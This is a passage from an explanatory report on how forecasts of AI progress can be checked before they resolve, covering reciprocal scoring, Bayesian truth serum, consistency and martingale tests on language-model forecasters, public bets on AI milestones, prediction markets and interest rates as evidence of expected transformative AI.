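Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on an answer other than the most careful one. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. A lazy guess might be zero, a quick search might suggest 100 million, and careful modelling might suggest 500 million. If all three say zero, they all win, and none of them gains by changing her answer. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one forecaster always does the careful modelling,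 and if everyone who does it expects to reach the same answer.

They also give a more general model, in which a forecaster who submits the number f receives

Payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

Here θ is the truth, m is the average forecast of the others, α is how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. Her best answer is an average of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of what the others will say, weighted by α and π. If everyone has independent and unbiased evidence, the two estimates are equal, so she reports what she believes.

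Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for predicting another group's forecast, which will differ from her own if she thinks that group is biased. Suppose she expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the other group will say 2055. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she should answer 2045, and if she cares only about the prize, she should answer 2055. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have no reason to expect bias from a panel with an excellent record. This is less convincing for AI, because both the superforecasters and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated its progress. A forecaster who knows this might reasonably expect the next panel to underestimate AI progress too, and reciprocal scoring would reward her for copying that mistake.

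Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster has no reason to use a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But some of the best evidence about AI timelines is confidential, like the data that Anthropic removed from METR's report. A larger group doesn't help if none of its members are allowed to see the evidence.

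Forecasters might also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other group. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the groups anonymous or using more than two.

### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, share prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group competed for prizes for matching the real outcomes, and the second for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. The third group entered a prize draw that did not depend on accuracy.

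The table shows each group's median error. Zero is the average error of the unscored group, and lower numbers are better. The unscored group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average.

| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
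| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against outcomes, and both worked better than no scoring. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the second measure, but that measure penalises honest uncertainty. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five points in a person's forecast, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so people get the best expected score by giving the same number for all five. The typical range was wider in the reciprocal group than in the outcome group on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain much of the difference in scores.

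This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but only weak evidence about AI timelines. The questions would be settled in less than four weeks, and participants could look up recent figures for all of them. The superforecasters were also competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. On a question about 2070, the panel would have no outcome to be scored against either.

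The second experiment shows what can go wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They also predicted how 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate, would change the number. Nobody can observe what a policy that was not adopted would have done, so the policy forecasts could not be scored against outcomes.

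The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order by how many lives each would save in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. But they also agreed on death forecasts that were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the real number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and almost three times that many people in the country had died by the end of September. A forecaster who had correctly predicted 379,000 for 2020 would have earned less than one who said 280,000.

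The teams weren't allowed to talk to each other, but they could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so their agreement isn't two independent confirmations. In the model above, if everyone's evidence is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, each forecaster still reports what she believes, the groups still agree, and the organiser still pays the full prize.

AI forecasters also share a lot of evidence, since most of them study the same benchmarks and METR's time horizons. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. A participant who gave 2.3% both as her own forecast and as her prediction of theirs would have had a perfect reciprocal score but a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Someone who answered 50% to both would have had a poor reciprocal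 score and a Brier score of 0.25.

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters to predict a panel's answer, so an organiser who chooses the panel largely decides which answer to reward. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament used reciprocal scoring as one of its incentives, and its superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4% while its domain experts put it at 3%.

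Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat scores of this kind as a "silver standard" to supplement real outcomes. They propose giving every slow question a "shadow", in which forecasters also predict the other team's answer. Forecasters get immediate feedback, and once the slow questions close, researchers can check whether those who predicted their peers well also predicted events well. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes such methods as almost as good as real results at identifying skilled forecasters, though they usually need many forecasts. Nobody has yet been able to test this for questions that take decades to close.

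### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different kind of peer score, the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how many people will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 30 out of 100 experts say that AGI will arrive before 2040, though all 100 had predicted that only 20 would say so. Each of the 30 scores the logarithm of 30/20, or 0.41. The other 70 each score the logarithm of 70/80, or −0.13. This method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so that they tend to expect it to be more common than people with other opinions do. Each person then has the best chance of giving a "surprisingly common" answer, meaning one more common than the group predicted, by answering honestly.

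Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method lets a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 say so, even if she knows that most people will say 2055. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which it made answers to online surveys more honest. However, it rewards sincerity rather than knowledge, so the 30 experts would still score higher than the other 70 if they had all got the idea from the same mistaken article. The theory also assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since, which seems a poor description of the AGI debate.

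### Probabilities that can't all be right

A checker can spot some inconsistent forecasts without a panel. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 30% chance by the end of 2035, the two probabilities are inconsistent. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, it has also arrived by the end of 2035, so the second probability can't be lower than the first.

A trader could make money from this mistake without knowing anything about AI. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets at her stated probabilities, each paying $1 if AGI arrives by a given date. The trader sells her the 2030 ticket for 40 cents and buys the 2035 ticket from her for 30 cents.

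| AGI arrives | Trader's result on the 2030 ticket | Trader's result on the 2035 ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | −60 cents | +70 cents | +10 cents |
| From 2031 to 2035 | +40 cents | +70 cents | +$1.10 |
| Later or never | +40 cents | −30 cents | +10 cents |

A guaranteed profit like this is called arbitrage. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use it to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. In their version, the trader bets against a market whose payments follow the logarithmic score. For two dates in the wrong order, with probabilities a and b, the largest profit the trader can guarantee works out as

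Profit = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Forecasts of 40% by 2030 and 30% by 2035 give a profit of 0.011. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. That threshold is about as bad as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. The same ten-point gap is more serious when the probabilities are near zero. Forecasts of 11% by 2030 and 1% by 2035 would give a profit of 0.057, about five times as much.

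In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 respondents contradicted themselves by giving an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. Different people answered the survey's questions about automating every task and automating every occupation, so perhaps no individual held both views, even though the gap between the two forecasts looks like another contradiction.

A forecaster who publishes a probability for every period, like the invented one in this report's first table, can't fail the check on dates, because her running total never falls. But she can still contradict herself in other ways. If she gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and superintelligence a 60% chance of following within a year if the researcher arrives by then, she must give the whole sequence a 30% chance to be consistent.

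### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold and wrote another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions closed between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers generated sets of logically related questions, asked the models each question separately, and compared their inconsistency with their Brier scores.

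The table shows correlations for some of the ten checks, using the arbitrage measure. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If one event implies another, the second is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 |
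| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A forecast equals the weighted average of its conditional versions | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row matters because stronger models tend to be better at everything. A model's errors on an exam unrelated to forecasting predicted its Brier score almost as well as the combined checks did. On both sets of questions, the two rules about conditional probabilities predicted the score much better than the exam did, while the implication check, which is the one that applies to end dates, predicted it slightly worse. Putting 2030 and 2035 probabilities in the right order is therefore very little evidence of forecasting skill.

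Some checks are also easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who says 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites, wordings and weighted averages. She fails the rule for conditional probabilities, because her answers imply a 25% chance that two events both happen (half of 50%), but she says 50%. This may help explain why that rule was more informative.

If inconsistency caused bad forecasts, removing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. They generated related questions and replaced the model's answers with the nearest consistent ones. This made the answers more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. The AGI example shows why. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035, the nearest consistent answers are about 35%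 for both. No trader can exploit those answers, but they imply that AGI has no chance of arriving between 2031 and 2035, which the forecaster almost certainly doesn't believe.

These results come from questions that closed within a few months. The researchers also built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that close by 2028. Anyone can already use the set to measure a model's consistency, and once the answers are known, the results should show whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

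### How much should a forecaster change her mind?

The checks so far compare forecasts made at one time, but a single forecast can also be checked as it changes. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to say 40% next month, she already has a reason to say 40% now. A rational forecaster's current probability must therefore equal the probability she expects, on average, to give later. Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale.

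*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this property to test whether people change their minds too much or too little. It measures movement by summing the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so on average she changes her mind only as much as she learns.

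The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast changes from p to q, then

Movement − uncertainty reduction = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster knows p already, and on average she expects q to equal p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, her forecast falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

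A hypothetical forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, lowers the estimate to 10% after a disappointing year, and raises it to 60% after a breakthrough.

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Her movement is 0.29, but she ends slightly less certain than she began, so her uncertainty reduction is −0.03. Her movement exceeds her uncertainty reduction by 0.32.

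A rational person could easily do the same, although it looks bad. Suppose the first year brings either a decisive success, which would raise her forecast to 100%, or a disappointment, which would lower it to 10%. For these forecasts to average 30%, the disappointment must have a probability of about 78%. Her forecast then goes from 10% to either 60% or 0%, and the rise must have a probability of one in six. She will therefore follow this path about 13% of the time.

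A checker needs much more movement than this to reject rationality from a single path. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% has an expected total movement of 0.21. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed 4.2 at most 5% of the time, and 4.2 is more than 14 times what this forecaster showed. Augenblick and Rabin prove tighter limits, but their limit for someone who starts at 50% is still 2.69. For a test that combines many questions, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 11 paths like hers. The questions would also have to be reasonably independent, and eleven questions about AI milestones would be closer to one question if the forecasts all moved on the day of METR's report.

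With enough data, the test can detect forecasters who revise too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so this seems to be a personal habit. Prices on a large sports betting market passed the test almost perfectly once the researchers removed very short-term fluctuations.

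### Predictable changes

Overreacting to news produces too much movement and underreacting too little, but the test can miss a forecaster who always drifts in the same direction. Suppose some news justifies an immediate rise from 30% to 60%. One forecaster makes the whole change at once, and her movement exceeds her uncertainty reduction by 0.12. Another moves to 40%, 50% and then 60% over three months, and her excess is 0.06. The second forecaster does better on this test, although anyone who had noticed her habit could have predicted her last two changes.

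A more direct test looks for patterns in the changes in belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models by comparing each model's belief at the start of its reasoning with its belief at the end. The test material came from forecasting sites, debates on an online forum and decisions about academic papers. A separate model estimated the beliefs from the reasoning. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the initial belief, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner.

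The slopes were mostly positive, so beliefs that began high tended to rise further than those that began low. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment and found it across many models and types of question. Where the right answers were known, models with more entrenchment were also less accurate. This suggests that the score is related to the quality of reasoning. As with consistency, though, a correlation among language models doesn't show that the same is true of people who forecast AGI.

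Poor measurements can distort both tests. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, warns that neither corrects for errors in the estimated beliefs. If an initial belief is accidentally recorded as too high, the next accurate measurement will look like a fall, which pushes the slope down. Random errors also make beliefs appear to move when they haven't. If a survey asks a new sample of people each time, its forecasts will therefore seem to change too often, even if opinion in the field hasn't changed.

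### What a series of medians can show

Forecasters seldom publish repeated probabilities for the same end date. More often, they publish a series of medians, as the AI Futures Project and Metaculus do. A median that keeps moving in a predictable direction can suggest that the forecaster is slow to absorb old news, but some predictable movement is normal until the milestone is reached.

Ben, the invented forecaster whose median is always 20 years away, shows why. Each year has about a 97% chance of passing without the milestone, and when it does, his median date moves one year later. In the other 3% of cases, the milestone arrives and the date jumps to the present. His mean date, about 29 years away, stays the same on average because the rare large jumps cancel out the frequent small delays. But his median date moves about 0.3 years later per year on average, even though his reasoning is perfect.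 Since AGI hasn't arrived, every real series of AGI forecasts so far contains only the delays.

The passage of time alone is less likely to explain a forecast date that keeps moving earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier each time, most recently to 2042. Respondents could have been repeatedly surprised, since AI did advance faster than most people expected. They could also have been slow to react to evidence that was available earlier, or the shift could partly reflect a change in who answered. The series can't distinguish between these explanations. But a reader who expects the next survey to give an even earlier date has a good reason to prefer a date before 2042 now.

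Large swings don't prove much either. Augenblick and Rabin show that no series of expected values is enough to reject rationality. A checker can tell when a probability has moved a lot because it must stay between 0% and 100%, but dates have no such limits. A three-year move would be large for someone sure of the date to within a few months, but it is small for Eli Lifland, whose August range for automated coding ran from 2027 to 2070. The equivalent rule for expected values is that movement should equal the reduction in variance, so a checker would need to know how uncertain the forecaster was each time.

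A published series of medians can therefore show when a forecaster changed her mind, in which direction and by how many years, but not whether she was right to do so. She could make her updates testable by giving probabilities for the same few dates each time, for instance for arrival by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035, with the same definition and conditions. Those probabilities could then be scored when the dates arrive.

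### Good scores and a wrong date

Suppose two expert panels both expect AGI around 2060. They predict each other's forecasts perfectly, their probabilities are consistent, and each year they make only the small revisions that another year without AGI requires. They would score well on every test in this section. If AGI arrived in 2032, they would be wrong by about 28 years, and nobody could have foreseen the error from their scores.

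A forecaster who fails these tests might still be closer to the truth than one who passes. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2032 and a 65% chance by 2035 has contradicted herself, so at least one number is wrong, but that doesn't show which one or whether her dates are too early. If her forecasts are far from the panel's, that shows only that she disagrees with it. If she revises her forecasts too much across many questions, she probably handles evidence badly, but that doesn't show whether AGI will come sooner or later than she thinks.

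## Bets and markets on AI milestones years ahead

Unlike a consistency check or a peer score, a bet depends on what happens. Before betting, two people have to agree on an event, a deadline and a way to judge whether the event happened, all of which a published prediction can leave vague.

### The Turing test by 2029

Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bet against him. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

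In the Turing test, a computer tries to convince judges, through typed conversation, that it is human. Alan Turing's 1950 description did not specify how long the conversations last or how skilled the judges are. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) supplies many of these details. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must at least equal that of two of the people.

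A test session has at least three trials, but the rules don't say how many the computer must pass. If it has an independent 30% chance of passing each trial, it will pass at least one of three about 66% of the time, but all three only about 3% of the time. A committee will write the detailed procedure, with one member from each side and a third chosen by those two, so its decision on this point could determine the winner. The rules also exclude judges who have enhanced their intelligence with machines, even with an external computer, which taken literally would leave very few eligible judges in 2029.

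The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is still open. A looser test might have ended it in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed a different version. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims. According to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020), forecasters, who stake no money, gave a computer an 85% chance in September 2025 of passing the bet's test in time. But their median date for a similar test was April 2029, so a deadline one year earlier might have made Kapor the favourite.

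### Eight tasks out of ten

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

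At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help, so he would lose if AI could do only the other seven. With a threshold of seven, he could win without AI producing any prize-worthy work. A later deadline would also help him, since it would give AI more time to master the hardest tasks.

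An agreed panel of judges will decide the bet, with broad discretion. A task counts if AI could have done it by the deadline for a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody tried. This protects Brundage if no company bothers to have AI write a screenplay, but the judges may have to rule on something untested. The two men have already amended the terms for biographies and mathematical proofs. The panel hasn't yet had to rule. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%.

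Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe offering Elon Musk a bet on an earlier version of the list. The pool grew to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. He later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025* that an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. That date has passed, but neither side won or lost because nobody accepted the offer.

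### Bets with the *AI 2027* authors

After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against it and soon confirmed two bets. In the first, Diego Basch pays $100 if AI reaches the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and receives $100 if it doesn't. Guillermo Rauch will judge.

Two of the group's three forecasters should have expected to lose, based on their August 2026 medians for automated coding. Their November forecasts imply that all three should now expect to win. Moving the deadline to the end of 2026 would make Basch the clear favourite.

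In the second bet, Jan Kulveit pays the group $800 if, as of April 2028, the scenario *AI 2027* has been at least as accurate as Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, and the group pays him $100 if it hasn't. The group needs only a one-in-nine chance of winning to break even, yet it complained in its post that it was practically giving Kulveit money. The possible judges include Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock and the three best AI models at the time.

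The published terms don't say how to measure accuracy. A judge who counts correct claims could reach a different verdict from one who gives the most weight to the largest events. By April 2028, a judge will be able to check the scenario's whole account of 2027, including the automation of AI research. A deadline at the end of 2026 would have helped the group by leaving out the scenario's riskiest claims.

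Most of the other offers were essentially bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so the group asked for bets on other questions, such as what would happen if one occurred.

Other forecasters have used one list of milestones with two deadlines. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* is about a bet by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that AI would achieve no more than one item on a list by the end of 2025. The items include a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal and a robot that reliably washes dishes. A second Manifold question extends the deadline to the end of 2029. Because an item stays achieved once AI has achieved it, Barnett and Besiroglu could win at the first deadline and lose at the second, but not the reverse.

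### Paying the pessimist in advance

Someone who correctly bets that AI will end the world can't collect the winnings. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, got around this in 2017 by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. Caplan writes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030.

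The bet is very similar to a loan. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The chance of doom hardly affects his choice between the bet and a bond, because he couldn't collect on either after the end of the world. The same applies to Yudkowsky, who would have got the same money on better terms from a bank loan if he could have borrowed at less than 5.5% above inflation.

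The bet is therefore weak evidence of what either man believed. If Yudkowsky valued money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, he would break even with a 50% chance of doom. If he discounted future money by 2% a year, he would break even with about a 35% chance, and at a 5.5% discount rate he would break even with no chance of doom. He also bet because Caplan had never lost a public bet, and he wanted to use that record to help save the world.

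The bet has just over three years left. Its criterion strongly favours Caplan, who wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. If AI takes control in 2028 but hasn't killed everyone by 2030, Yudkowsky will have been right about much of what he feared but will still owe $200. He would win in that case if the criterion were humans losing control, and a 2040 deadline would give his prediction more time to come true.

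Greg Colbourn has since accepted similar terms. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that Caplan paid him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. This bet offers Caplan a higher yearly return because it began later but doubles his money by the same date. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet, in which Colbourn received €10,000, on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. If AI kills everyone in 2028, Colbourn will have lost this bet but won the one with Caplan.

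### Winning money when everyone is rich

Extreme abundance causes a milder version of the same problem, because extra money is worth less to people who already have plenty. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier.

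The terms cover many possible disputes. Growth is measured against the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. But an AI that automates all research in 2030 won't help MacAskill's side if factories and power plants take until 2035 to catch up. A later deadline or a threshold of 5% would considerably improve that side's chances.

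At four-to-one odds, MacAskill's side breaks even with a 20% chance of winning. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If the winners were four times as rich when they collected, each $4 would be worth only $1 to them, and they would need a 50% chance to break even. This bet reduces the problem by settling as soon as the data show a qualifying quarter. If the winners were only 15% richer when it settled, the break-even chance would be about 22%.

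The problem is larger for a bet on a bigger change. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if AI's effects are dramatic enough by the end of 2044, and one test involves a fourfold rise in world output. Caplan decides whether this plausibly happened, so Karnofsky has to trust his opponent's judgement as well as his willingness to pay.

Paying believers in advance would also help here, because they could spend the money before the abundance they expect arrives and repay it if the abundance doesn't come. MacAskill and Moll chose to deposit no money and rely on their reputations.

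### The price of a distant dollar

Prediction markets usually require traders to pay when they buy, and a long wait then distorts the price. At 5% interest, 61 cents grows to $1 in ten years, so a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth 61 cents today. A contract with a 50% chance of paying is worth half that:

Price = probability ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years = 0.5 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $0.31

Someone who reads the price as a probability will think the event has a 31% chance instead of 50%.

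The price of an unlikely event can be too high for the same reason. On many exchanges, a "yes" share and a "no" share together cost $1. If an event has a 2% chance of happening within ten years, a "no" share is worth about 60 cents today. The "yes" price could therefore stay at 35 cents, because a trader would have to pay 65 cents for a "no" share, which is more than it is worth.

If a contract can close early as "yes", the wait for payment lowers the prices of "yes" and "no" shares by different amounts. For an event with a constant yearly risk and a 50% chance of happening within ten years, a "yes" share is worth about 41 cents because it may pay out soon. A "no" share is worth only 31 cents because its owner must wait the full ten years. An exchange can correct most of these distortions by paying interest on traders' tied-up money.

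### Contracts on an OpenAI announcement

Current AGI markets have short deadlines, so interest rates affect their prices less than their resolution rules do. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has shown prices for a contract from the exchange Kalshi.

| OpenAI announces AGI | Price as a probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 26% |
| Before 2030 | 44% |

The contract pays "yes" traders if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. They get nothing if Anthropic builds AGI first, but they win if OpenAI makes the announcement using a weak definition, even if most experts disagree. The prices therefore reflect forecasts of both the technology and one company's public statements.

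Polymarket, another exchange, has a similar contract that ends on 31 December 2026. By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged only about $78,000 on it, according to Struct, compared with the $300,000 that MacAskill, Moll and the other three have at stake. Struct also shows that Polymarket's contract for 2025 drew about $358,000 in trading, and that "yes" shares eventually sold for a tenth of a cent. Anyone who bought "yes" because they expected AGI from another company, or an AGI that OpenAI chose not to announce, would have lost for reasons unrelated to their view of the technology.

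Employees who know what their company plans to announce have an advantage in prediction markets. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are trying to stop employees from betting on these markets using confidential information. Insider trading can make prices more accurate, but it also gives outsiders a reason not to trade.

Markets on extinction have the same payment problem that Yudkowsky faced. On Manifold, where people trade play money, traders at some point put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 7%. Another market stood at 12%, but it was due to cancel all its trades in 2027. Neither number is a reliable estimate. In the first market, traders who correctly bet on extinction can never collect. In the second, nobody gains or loses from the final answer, so traders have little reason to be careful.

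### Interest rates as a forecast of AI timelines

If many people expected doom or abundance soon, they would all want to borrow on terms like Yudkowsky's, and few would want to lend. Interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates therefore reveal when investors expect transformative AI. They start with a standard formula:

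r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, and σ measures how willing they are to move spending between years. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see.

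This invented example applies the same assumptions to a 30-year bond, with growth at 1% until AI changes it.

| What investors expect | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.0% |
| 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% after 10 years | 2.4% |
| 50% chance of that jump after 25 years | 3.5% |
| 50% chance of that jump after 10 years | 4.4% |
| 50% chance of extinction after 10 years | 4.4% |
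| Certain jump after 10 years | 20.5% |

A bond is valuable mainly in futures where its owner is alive and not extremely rich, so its price mostly reflects those futures. Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't think transformation is nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance, since other influences on rates could easily hide a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

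In the original post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Interest rates alone can't show which is true.

Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and real interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where higher rates tended to precede faster growth. They acknowledge that the data points aren't independent. None of these countries grew at close to 30% in that time, so applying the result to transformative AI means going far beyond the evidence.

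Faster growth also doesn't always make people want to save less. If AI makes the future much more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. If people care mainly about how their spending compares with their neighbours', an extra dollar won't become less valuable to them when everyone gets richer together. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth could bring new goods that people want so much that extra money stays valuable even when they have plenty. Chow and colleagues accept that all these cases are possible. The last two would weaken the link between rates and abundance, but not the one between rates and extinction.

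Interest rates could also rise because people compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, expecting that wealth to have strategic value. In a model by Maresca (2025), this competition raises rates well before any breakthrough and makes them diverge from the returns on productive capital. An observer couldn't tell how much of a rise came from this competition and how much from expected growth.

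In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect transformative AI sooner.

With so few dates, unrelated news could have had a large effect. Three of the releases came within five weeks in late 2023, so a single change in inflation expectations might have affected all three. The results for longer-dated bonds are statistically significant only if the release dates were effectively random. Yields also seem to have started falling before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

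The fall is hard to interpret even if AI caused it. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, "doom" and "bliss" affect bond prices in the same way, because money no longer matters after either. Investors may have become less hopeful about growth, less worried about extinction, or both.
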